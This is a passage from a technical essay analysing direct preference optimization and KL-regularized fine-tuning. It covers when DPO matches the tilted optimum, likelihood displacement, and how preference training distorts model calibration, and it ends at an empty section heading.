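This loss is smallest when βg = log[p/(1 − p)], the Bradley–Terry reward difference. The policy's odds are then the reference's odds multiplied by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β), as in the earlier calculation where a majority became near-unanimity. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that perfect DPO and perfect reinforcement learning on the fitted reward both give these odds.

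In the four-answer example, the rewards imply that 73% of people prefer B to A, 50% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer D to B. Fitting just these three comparisons at β = 1 determines the odds between all four answers and reproduces the β = 1 column of the table.

The result needs preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with neither response in a pair winning every time. It also needs enough votes to reveal the true proportions, comparisons that link all the responses the reference model can generate, and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair.

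A DPO-trained policy, like almost any policy, is the tilted optimum of its own implied reward, β·log[π(y)/ρ(y)]. It is unclear whether this reward matches people's preferences, including preferences about responses they never compared.

### When no reward fits

Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so 69% must prefer a to c. If only 60% do, people still rank the three responses consistently, but no set of rewards gives all three percentages.

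In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of failure by adding up the preference log-odds around a triangle of responses: a over b, b over c, and c over a. If preferences come from rewards, the sum is always zero. They call the average squared sum the triangle-curl and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences have a Bradley–Terry representation. A larger network can't remove the error from a positive triangle-curl.

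Such preferences can arise even when each person is consistent. For example, three equal groups might rank three responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO minimizes its loss by treating all three pairs as ties, which leaves the responses' relative odds the same as under the reference model. The loss stays at 0.693, although a model that could predict each comparison separately would reach 0.637.

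A separate reward model has the same limitation, because it also assigns each response a single number. If it were fitted to the same pairs without limits on capacity, its rewards would match DPO's, and the exact optimum for those rewards would be the DPO policy. So preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model don't by themselves make DPO's result differ from that of the older two-stage method.

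DPO and KL-regularized reward maximization can reach different optima when the policy has limited capacity. Wills and colleagues cite work by Gopalan and colleagues (2026) on preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model but that a restricted policy can't represent. The difference can be large, as in the earlier two-digit example, where only 00 and 11 earn a reward and the policy must choose its digits independently. If DPO sees every pair equally often, its best policy at every β is a fair coin flip for each digit, because favoring 0 as the first digit helps with some pairs and hurts equally with others. Half the output then earns no reward. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty under the same restriction at β = 0.1 gives a policy that produces the same rewarded string over 99.9% of the time. It scores 0.86 on that objective, compared with 0.50 for DPO.

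### When one answer always wins

If everyone prefers w, the log-odds of the preference are infinite, so the optimal gap is infinite too. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches a minimum. At β = 0.1, a pair's loss falls to 0.01 when the gap is 46 nats and to 0.001 when it is 69. With a larger β, the loss reaches these values at smaller gaps, but for any β, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred one's goes to zero in the limit. Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in 2023.

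Training data often look unanimous, though unanimous preferences may be rare. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either have one rater per pair or release only the majority's choice. A pair that people would split 60:40 then enters the loss just as a unanimous one would. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) makes the related objection that DPO-style methods treat labels as certain even though human judgments vary. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can still limit the gaps if the network generalizes across those pairs instead of memorizing each one.

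Reward models are fitted with the same logistic loss, so their scores can also grow without limit. But developers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, so β sets the tradeoff between a finite reward and divergence from the reference model. DPO uses a single loss to fit the reward and train the policy. When every label for a pair favors the same response, only early stopping or some other limit on training keeps the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards finite.

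Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. Its loss for a pair is [g − 1/(2β)]², where β is the penalty coefficient. If a fraction p of people prefer w in a single pair, the best gap is (p − ½)/β. At β = 0.1, a unanimous preference moves the log-odds by 5 nats. A 60% majority moves them by 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, while DPO would multiply them by 58. IPO's solution for the pair is still a tilted distribution, but its reward difference is p − ½, which can't exceed one half, instead of the log-odds of p.

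### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss contains only probability ratios between compared responses. Suppose the reference model gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. People have compared only a with b, and 73% prefer a. At β = 1, DPO fixes the odds of a to b at 2.7:1 but does not constrain the probability of c.

| | a | b | c | DPO loss | KL to the reference (nats) |
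| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c gets 10% | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.582 | 0.14 |
| c gets 90% | 7% | 3% | 90% | 0.582 | 1.16 |
| Tilted optimum, if c is as good as b | 64% | 24% | 12% | 0.582 | 0.12 |

The policy that nearly always writes c has moved much further from the reference, but the DPO loss has no term for that distance. β only sets how far the compared pair should move. At β = 1, an explicit KL penalty would subtract about one extra unit of reward from this policy's objective, so moving there would raise the objective only if c had a high reward.

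*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the coverage condition using a graph that links each pair of responses people compared. If the graph for a prompt is connected, matching the preferences between compared pairs fixes the relative probabilities of all the responses in it. But a typical dataset has only a few responses per prompt, out of the enormous number a language model can write. The probabilities of the rest depend on how the network's shared parameters generalize.

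Two 2024 papers, by Xu and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, traced differences between DPO and PPO to how well the data cover possible responses. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every response the policy might write, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples can work with data that cover only responses near the reference. The KL penalty keeps the policy in that region, and fresh samples make it possible to measure the penalty.

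### Preferred responses that lose probability

The gap between the preferred and rejected responses can grow even when both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability "likelihood displacement".

The formula predicts some displacement. At the tilted optimum, a response loses probability whenever its reward is below β·log Z, even if it was preferred in its own comparison. In the four-answer example, B is preferred to A, yet at β = 0.1 B's probability falls from 0.30 to under 0.001 because D has a higher reward. Whether a fall is a mistake therefore depends on which responses gained probability.

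Razin and colleagues did this in a very simple setting, where each prompt was a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
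| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

The last row is mostly harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, which had not appeared in any comparison.

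Their explanation concerns the vectors a model uses to score tokens. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the context's vector, and DPO pushes the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors for No, Never and Yes are (−2, 1), (−3, 0) and (2, 1), and No is preferred to Never. No minus Never is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the three logits by −1, −3 and +3. The model now favours No over Never more strongly, which matches the preference data, but Yes gains the most. The vectors for No and Never have a lot in common, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

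Razin and colleagues got the same result when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with IPO. IPO has a finite target for the gap, so unbounded gaps can't be the whole explanation. Without coverage, the loss doesn't determine the probability of Yes, which then depends on the geometry of the network.

For longer responses, they derived a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from preferred refusals to harmful answers, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

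These were small or mid-sized models from 2024. But the possibility follows from the loss, and in October 2026 Wills and colleagues still gave it as one reason why a good DPO fit doesn't guarantee better responses.

### Do trained models rank responses as the optimum would?

Chen and colleagues tested the odds formula using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The exact optimum needn't score 100%. If the rejected response's log-probability under the reference is 10 nats higher, a 60% majority for the preferred response at β = 0.1 raises its log-odds by only 4 nats, and the optimum still ranks the pair wrongly. So they computed an ideal accuracy from the formula, using comparisons with four human votes each and values of β from 0.01 to 10.

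The table shows two open models before and after DPO. The length-normalized rows use the geometric average probability per token.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Ideal: lowest / median / highest across β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, whole response | 41.5% | 42.1% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, length-normalized | 54.5% | 54.3% | 86% / 98% / 100% |
| Tulu-2-7B, whole response | 41.9% | 42.1% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
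| Tulu-2-7B, length-normalized | 53.2% | 53.4% | 87% / 97% / 100% |

DPO barely changed the rankings, but the ideal figures are somewhat suspect. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the losing side's share of the preference to 0.001. If the true preference were 90%, four raters would agree on it 66% of the time, and the calculation would then overstate the log-odds threefold. The lowest whole-response figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, a preference of 999 to 1 changes the log-probability gap between two responses by only 0.69 nats, and the gap between long responses under the reference is usually much larger than that. The ideal figure at this β should therefore be close to the 42% the models started with.

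The comparisons also came from a separate evaluation set, so poor generalization could account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues' own training runs avoid that problem because they tracked rankings on 1,000 of the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on a public preference dataset. When its validation loss was lowest, Pythia correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

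The loss gives little incentive to go further. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss is below log(1 + e^(−βc)). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.31 for c = 10 but 0.007 for c = 50. A model can greatly reduce its average loss by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

Each training pair had only one label, so it is impossible to tell how many of those rankings the exact optimum would have corrected. Pairs with many votes would allow a direct test, because at the optimum, β times the gap equals the log-odds of the vote for every pair.

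Wills and colleagues propose a measure that fits the DPO loss more closely. Under their contextual preference accuracy, a pair counts as correct if training moved the odds towards the response that people prefer, regardless of which one the reference favoured. They show that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. An excess of 0.005 therefore guarantees a shortfall of no more than 10 percentage points. The measure does not depend on the size of the move, so a policy with every gap ten times too large would have a perfect score and still be far from the tilted optimum.

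Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better text either. In Chen and colleagues' runs, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses) rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Is the equivalence conditional on a good reference?

Yang and colleagues argue that the derivation of DPO has a hidden assumption: the tilted optimum must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the odds formula, this requires

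log[ρ(w)/ρ(l)] > −[r(w) − r(l)]/β

They claim that DPO and reward maximization with a KL penalty are equivalent only if this holds for every pair in the data. They say that if the reference favors the rejected response too strongly, DPO improves on the reference but never comes to favor the chosen response.

The derivation doesn't need this condition. Suppose the reference model gives response w 4.7% of the combined probability of a pair of responses, 60% of people prefer w, and β = 1. The tilted optimum then gives w 6.9%, which violates the condition. The DPO loss also reaches its minimum at 6.9% when 60% of the labels favor w.

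In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra works either way. They argue instead that the DPO loss always falls as the gap grows, so its optimum is at infinity while the tilted optimum is finite. But that is true of any pair whose labels all point the same way. Their proof that the methods disagree relies on such one-way labels, whereas their proof that the methods agree relies on labels in Bradley–Terry proportions. They have rediscovered the problem of deterministic preferences, which a better reference wouldn't fix.

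The paper also defines an "undesirable" region of policies that have moved towards the preferred response but still favour the rejected one. Whenever the paper's condition fails strictly, the tilted optimum lies in that region. A method that always escapes the region therefore has a different optimum in those cases.

Their measurements do show how much the reference matters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reference's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47 nats, and the reward shifted them by only 0.20 nats on average. That is an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean people prefer the winner 50.5% of the time. The reward was probably on a smaller scale than that model assumes. If every pair had a reward difference of 2 (an 88% preference) and the reference's log-odds were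 normally distributed, about 30% of pairs would still violate the condition.

The proposed repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the objective that rewards a higher log-odds for the preferred response. The resulting loss is −log σ(βg − m), with a margin

m = γ · [1/ρ(w) + 1/ρ(l)]

where γ sets the strength. With Bradley–Terry labels, the margin moves the best log-odds by a further m/β nats, so the new optimum is no longer the tilted optimum for the original reward. For long responses the margin is also enormous, because ρ(w) may be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰. Unless the code normalizes these probabilities for length, the loss would go on pushing the two responses apart at full strength however far they had moved.

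Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and nine other methods. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, with those on the first corrected for response length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
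| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2, and on Arena-Hard the two methods' 90% intervals do not quite overlap. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. With the damaged references and a newer judge, DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. The tilted optimum keeps the reference's faults, so a method that departs from that optimum can do better when the reference is bad.

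### DPO against PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported in 2023 that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. But in 2024, Xu and colleagues reported that carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and programming. Which method does better evidently depends on the task, the data and the tuning.

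Equal win rates would be weak evidence that two policies have the same distribution. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the optimum has an average reward of 1.34. A policy that gives A 33% of the time and D 67% of the time has the same average reward but never gives B or C. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.6 nats, compared with 0.8 for the optimum, and its KL divergence from the optimum is 0.8 nats.

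Plotting reward against KL from the reference is more informative. If two policies have the same average reward and the same KL from the reference, then by the shortfall identity they also have the same reverse KL from the tilted optimum for that reward. They can still differ from each other, so DPO could match PPO on such a plot even if the two had dropped different answers.

Online versions of DPO partly fix the coverage problem by sampling new pairs from the current policy, having a person or a model label them, and training on the result. In the example with the uncompared response c, a policy that wrote c 90% of the time would soon sample it alongside a or b, and training on the new labels would correct its probability. Chen and colleagues recommend such fresh comparisons, citing evidence that they make preference training more effective. If each round also replaces the reference with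 the current policy, the tilt compounds from round to round, as it does in PPO.

Whether DPO targets the tilted optimum also depends on how the new pairs are labelled. If a reward model labels them by always picking the higher-scoring response, every preference is deterministic, and the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards has no finite optimum. For the tilted optimum to be the target, the labeller would have to pick the lower-scoring response with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, which is 27% when the rewards differ by 1.

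## Do changes in calibration fit the formula?

Fine-tuning that concentrates probability on fewer answers also makes a model look more certain of those answers. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Calibration is much easier to measure than the distance to the tilted optimum, because measuring it requires only questions with known answers.

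### Three kinds of confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 70% of them has an ECE of 0.20. A model that gives each of four options 25% has an ECE of zero but is no more accurate than random guessing, so a low ECE doesn't imply accurate answers. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

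Researchers can measure a model's confidence in three ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability the model gives to an option's letter, usually rescaled so that the options' probabilities sum to 1. On an open question, they can sample many responses, group those that give the same answer, and use the share of responses in the largest group. They can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

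The formula applies directly to option probabilities and to agreement between samples, because both are computed from the policy's distribution. A stated confidence is part of the response's text, so the formula determines how often "90% sure" appears in the optimal policy's responses, but it doesn't require that number to match the probability of the answer.

### Two answers at the optimum

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a and b, and the reference model is calibrated. Under the odds formula, the optimum's log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap between a and b divided by β. The effect on calibration therefore depends on how the gap varies between questions. If the gap is always k times the reference's log-odds, the optimum multiplies all log-odds by 1 + k/β, and if the gap is the same on every question, it shifts them all by the same amount. The table shows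 a factor of 2.5 and a shift of 1.

| Reference's probability for a | Log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | Log-odds shifted by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 11% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 89% | 86% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 96% |

Multiplying the log-odds makes the model overconfident in whichever answer was already more likely. A temperature of 2.5 undoes this exactly, because it divides all log-odds by 2.5. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds undoes the shift, but no temperature does. In the 50% row, for example, the shifted model puts a above 50%, and dividing its log-odds by any positive number keeps a above 50%. So if a single temperature restores calibration and the model is at its optimum, the reward gap was probably close to proportional to the reference's log-odds.

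Typicality bias would make the reward gap between two answers proportional to the reference model's log-odds, because it adds α·log ρ(y) to the reward. Multiplying those log-odds by 2.5 requires α to be 1.5 times β. The gap would also be proportional if raters were exactly as uncertain as the reference model, so that 70% of them preferred any answer to which the model assigns 70% probability. The Bradley–Terry reward gap would then equal the reference model's log-odds, and fine-tuning would multiply those log-odds by 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this factor is 11, which raises a probability of 70% to 99.99%.

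The pattern is more complicated when the reward model has information the reference lacks. Suppose it adds independent evidence that favours a by 2 to 1, with a reward gap of log 2. At β = 1 the optimum is the correct Bayesian posterior, so it stays calibrated. At β = 0.1 the optimum counts the same evidence ten times. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, the optimum gives a 99.9%, although a is right only 67% of the time. A temperature of 10 would weight the evidence correctly but would also divide the reference's own log-odds by ten. A single temperature can therefore correct only part of the error when the reference's log-odds vary between questions.

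With a verifiable reward, the optimum can be underconfident on its training prompts. Suppose the reference assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer on each question, and that answer is right 70% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimum assigns the correct answer 95% where the reference's most likely answer was right and 76% where it was wrong. The optimum's most likely answer is therefore always correct, but its confidence is well below 100%. At β = 0.1, the underconfidence nearly vanishes because the correct answer gets over 99.9% in both cases.

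Agreement between samples is more complicated because each answer can be phrased in many ways. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference. Every phrasing of the first has a reward of 0.5, while half the phrasings of the second have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 1. The average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.1 the optimum gives the second answer 98.7% of the probability. A reward for style can therefore create strong agreement on an answer without any information about whether it is right.

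### One temperature for three tests

The best-known early result comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that large pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The models they fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. Using the same temperature for all three makes the result more convincing, since a separately fitted temperature can reduce the error of almost any overconfident model.

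A reward gap proportional to the reference's log-odds would produce this pattern, but the size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the exact optimum. Kadavath and colleagues trained these models exactly as Bai and colleagues had, with β = 0.001. At the optimum, multiplying the reference's log-odds by 2.5 would require the reward to rise by only 0.0015 for each nat of those log-odds. Two answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% would differ in reward by 0.0033, which corresponds to people preferring the likelier answer 50.08% of the time. If the reward gap instead equalled the reference's log-odds, the optimum would multiply those log-odds by 1,001.

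More likely, training stopped long before the optimum. In the simple case where stopping early is equivalent to a larger β, a reward gap equal to the log-odds and an effective β of 0.67 would give the observed factor of 2.5. The result would then fit the form of the tilt, but with a much stronger penalty than the one in the objective. The comparison is still loose, because the models were trained on conversations and tested on exam questions, which the formula doesn't cover. Kadavath and colleagues presented the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't fix.

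OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's option probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and fine-tuning made the match significantly worse. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method and didn't report whether adjusting the temperature would restore the match. On a separate set of multiple-choice exams, the two versions were about equally accurate on average. This is consistent with fine-tuning having multiplied all log-odds by the same positive number, which never changes which option is most likely. But average accuracy can also stay the same when many individual answers change, so these results don't show which kind of distortion occurred.

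### How much does a temperature repair?

Newer work on open models finds that fitting a single temperature often corrects only part of the miscalibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) chose four models with notably poor calibration. Three had been trained with DPO, and the paper describes the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The questions came from three multiple-choice datasets, with 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the ECE before and after each of two corrections: a single fitted temperature, and brief supervised fine-tuning on the correct options.

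| | Before repair | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

A temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. It would have removed nearly all of the error if the reference models were calibrated and the reward gap were exactly proportional to their log-odds. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that Xiao and colleagues kept out of the calibration data, the temperature removed 74% of Vicuna's error but only 12% of Olmo's. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had needed only one temperature for three tests.

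A constant bias towards one letter doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining error. Xiao and colleagues also measured classwise error, which checks the probabilities of each option letter separately. If a model consistently gave option A too much probability, this error would be large and a temperature would do little to reduce it. But the temperature removed 50% to 65% of this error on the original datasets, and reduced it more than fine-tuning did for all four models.

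The fine-tuning results are weak evidence about the form of the tilt, because the fine-tuning uses the correct answers and so can teach the model new facts as well as adjust its confidence. Vicuna's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, for example, rose from 52% to 62%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the original overconfidence to preference collapse that spreads from the compared responses to exam questions. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns generalization and would apply whether the policy was at its optimum or far from it.

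Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor to choose a different temperature for each token. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, they report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which also suggests that one factor isn't enough. The formula allows the factor to vary, since the ratio of the reward gap to the log-odds can differ between prompts. But a more flexible method would fit most kinds of miscalibration better, so the improvement isn't specific evidence for a tilt.

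### Agreement between sampled answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

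Pretrained models, including very small ones, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly. Fine-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The most useful comparison is between three successive models based on Mistral-7B. The pretrained model and the supervised fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the model further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because DPO started from the supervised model, this comparison separates its effect from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

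Nakkiran and colleagues explain good calibration with the same operation as the tilted optimum. For each question, they multiply the probability of every response that gives the model's most common answer by exp(t), then rescale. The value of t may depend on the model's confidence but not on whether the answer is right. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such tilt lowers its cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimizes. Pretraining should therefore already have made any such tilt that lowers the loss and is easy to learn.

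This theorem also clarifies how a reward affects a calibrated reference. If the reward favours the most common answer by an amount that depends only on the reference's confidence, the optimum becomes more confident but no more accurate, so it must lose calibration, whatever the model's size. It can stay calibrated only if the reward contains information about which answers are right and β gives that information the correct weight. Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes cross-entropy, which may be why it did less damage to calibration in the Mistral comparison.

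Overconfidence after DPO is compatible with the formula, but it could also arise because nearly unanimous preference labels pushed the policy past its optimum. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing β and the reward gaps between the grouped answers.

Writing out their reasoning on mathematics problems made pretrained models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned, so pretraining can't easily correct the mismatch. If fine-tuning then multiplied the log-odds by a factor above 1, it would at first improve calibration.

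When the fine-tuned models wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. This doesn't contradict the formula, because a single factor could produce both results if the pretrained model's underconfidence differed between the two sets. These tests used prompts that elicit reasoning, and the results may not extend to models trained specifically to reason.

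### When the reward favours confident wording

Stated confidence can behave differently from the other two kinds. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, even after fitting a temperature to the assigned probabilities. So fine-tuning can distort a model's distribution over answers and still leave it able to state more accurate probabilities in words.

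Fine-tuning can also distort the confidence a model states in its answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to pairs of good and bad responses. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models they tested consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when the response was bad.

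The exact optimum would amplify this bias. Suppose the reference writes "confidence 9" rather than "confidence 3" 73% of the time when its answer is probably right and 27% of the time when it is doubtful (log-odds of 1 and −1). If the reward for writing 9 is 0.2 higher and β is 0.05, the log-odds rise by 4 in both cases. The optimum then writes 9 after 99% of the answers that are probably right and 95% of the doubtful ones. The answers don't improve, because the bonus is the same for all of them. Changing the temperature can't fix the scores, because 9 remains more likely than 3 after a doubtful answer.

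The direction of the calibration changes in the training runs supports this account. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, first on ordinary prompts and then on a set where a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. They also repeated the second run with a reward model they had fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The table gives the ECE of the stated scores when the model answered without written reasoning.

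| | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.093 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.068 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.096 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.027 |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on four of the six datasets but raised Mistral-7B's on five. Part of Llama's improvement may come from better answers rather than lower confidence scores. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. When the training prompts asked for confidence, so that the reward model's bias could affect the reward, Llama's error ended higher than it started on five of the six datasets. Replacing only the reward model then lowered the error on all six for both Llama and Mistral. This is good evidence that the biased reward caused some of the overconfidence,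 but it doesn't show that the shift was the size the formula requires.

A reward model that penalizes hedging can still favor plain statements over emphatic ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these averages applied to three versions of one answer, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would almost always choose the plain version. People who read the answers relied on plain statements 86% of the time, nearly as often as on emphatic ones (89%) and far more than on hedged ones (10%). The optimal policy could therefore sound very confident to readers even if it never explicitly claimed certainty.

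The researchers also tried the highest available sampling temperatures, and models still used emphatic wording more often than hedged wording. A constant reward bonus for emphasis would have this effect, since raising the temperature doesn't change which wording is more likely. But emphatic wording may have been more likely even before fine-tuning, which would explain the result without the reward.

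### Which findings count for or against the formula?

The work on stated confidence fits the formula best, because Leng and colleagues changed the reward but kept the training prompts the same, and the errors moved in the predicted direction. The single temperature that Kadavath and colleagues found fits the form of a proportional tilt, but its size conflicts with the exact optimum at the β they appear to have used, unless the reward barely distinguished likely from unlikely answers.

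The partial repairs to calibration that Xiao and colleagues report conflict with a strictly proportional reward gap, but not with the formula, which allows any reward. An informative reward at small β would leave the same kind of remaining error. GPT-4's loss of calibration and most of Nakkiran and colleagues' comparisons can't show whether the formula fits, because the reward gaps on the tested questions, β, or both are unknown.

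A decisive test would be to include questions with known rewards in training and check whether the log-odds of each pair of answers change by the amount the odds formula predicts. This would test the formula even if the reference model was badly calibrated, and would show whether a model became overconfident because of its reward or because training missed the optimum.

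## Can the result be read as bounded rationality?

A perfectly rational agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, however much work it takes to find. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers instead search until they find an option that is good enough. Theories of bounded rationality describe choice under limits of time, memory or computing power. One of them gives the same formula as KL-regularized fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model could be interpreted as an agent that pursues reward but lacks the resources to search for the best response.

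### A price for moving away from the default

*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) starts with an agent that has a default distribution over its options. Deliberation changes this distribution, and larger changes cost more. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the cost from assumptions about narrowing a set of options to a smaller set. The cost depends only on p, the smaller set's share of the probability, and rises as p falls. The costs of successive steps add, so going from 100 equally likely options to 1 costs the same as going from 100 to 10 and then from 10 to 1. Only a logarithm turns products of probabilities into sums, so the cost must be −β·log p for some positive β.

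Averaged over the agent's final choices, this cost is β times the KL divergence from the default distribution. An agent that maximizes expected utility minus that cost therefore has the objective J, with utility as the reward and the default as the reference, and its best policy is the tilted optimum. The agent becomes perfectly rational as β falls to zero and stays closer to its default as β grows.

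Theorists defend the KL divergence as a general stand-in for effort. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) argues that the use of any resource must increase with the amount of information an agent processes. But *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out that the divergence ignores how similar the options are. If the default gives an option zero probability, moving to it makes the divergence infinite, even if the option closely resembles the agent's usual choice. A similar problem remains when no probability is zero, because an unusual spelling of the right answer can add as many nats to the divergence as an unrelated sentence.

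The formula also has uses that don't involve limited resources. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists work that applies the same mathematics to game theory, KL control and decisions that are robust to a wrong model. So an objective of this form doesn't by itself show that an agent is bounded.

### Searching at random

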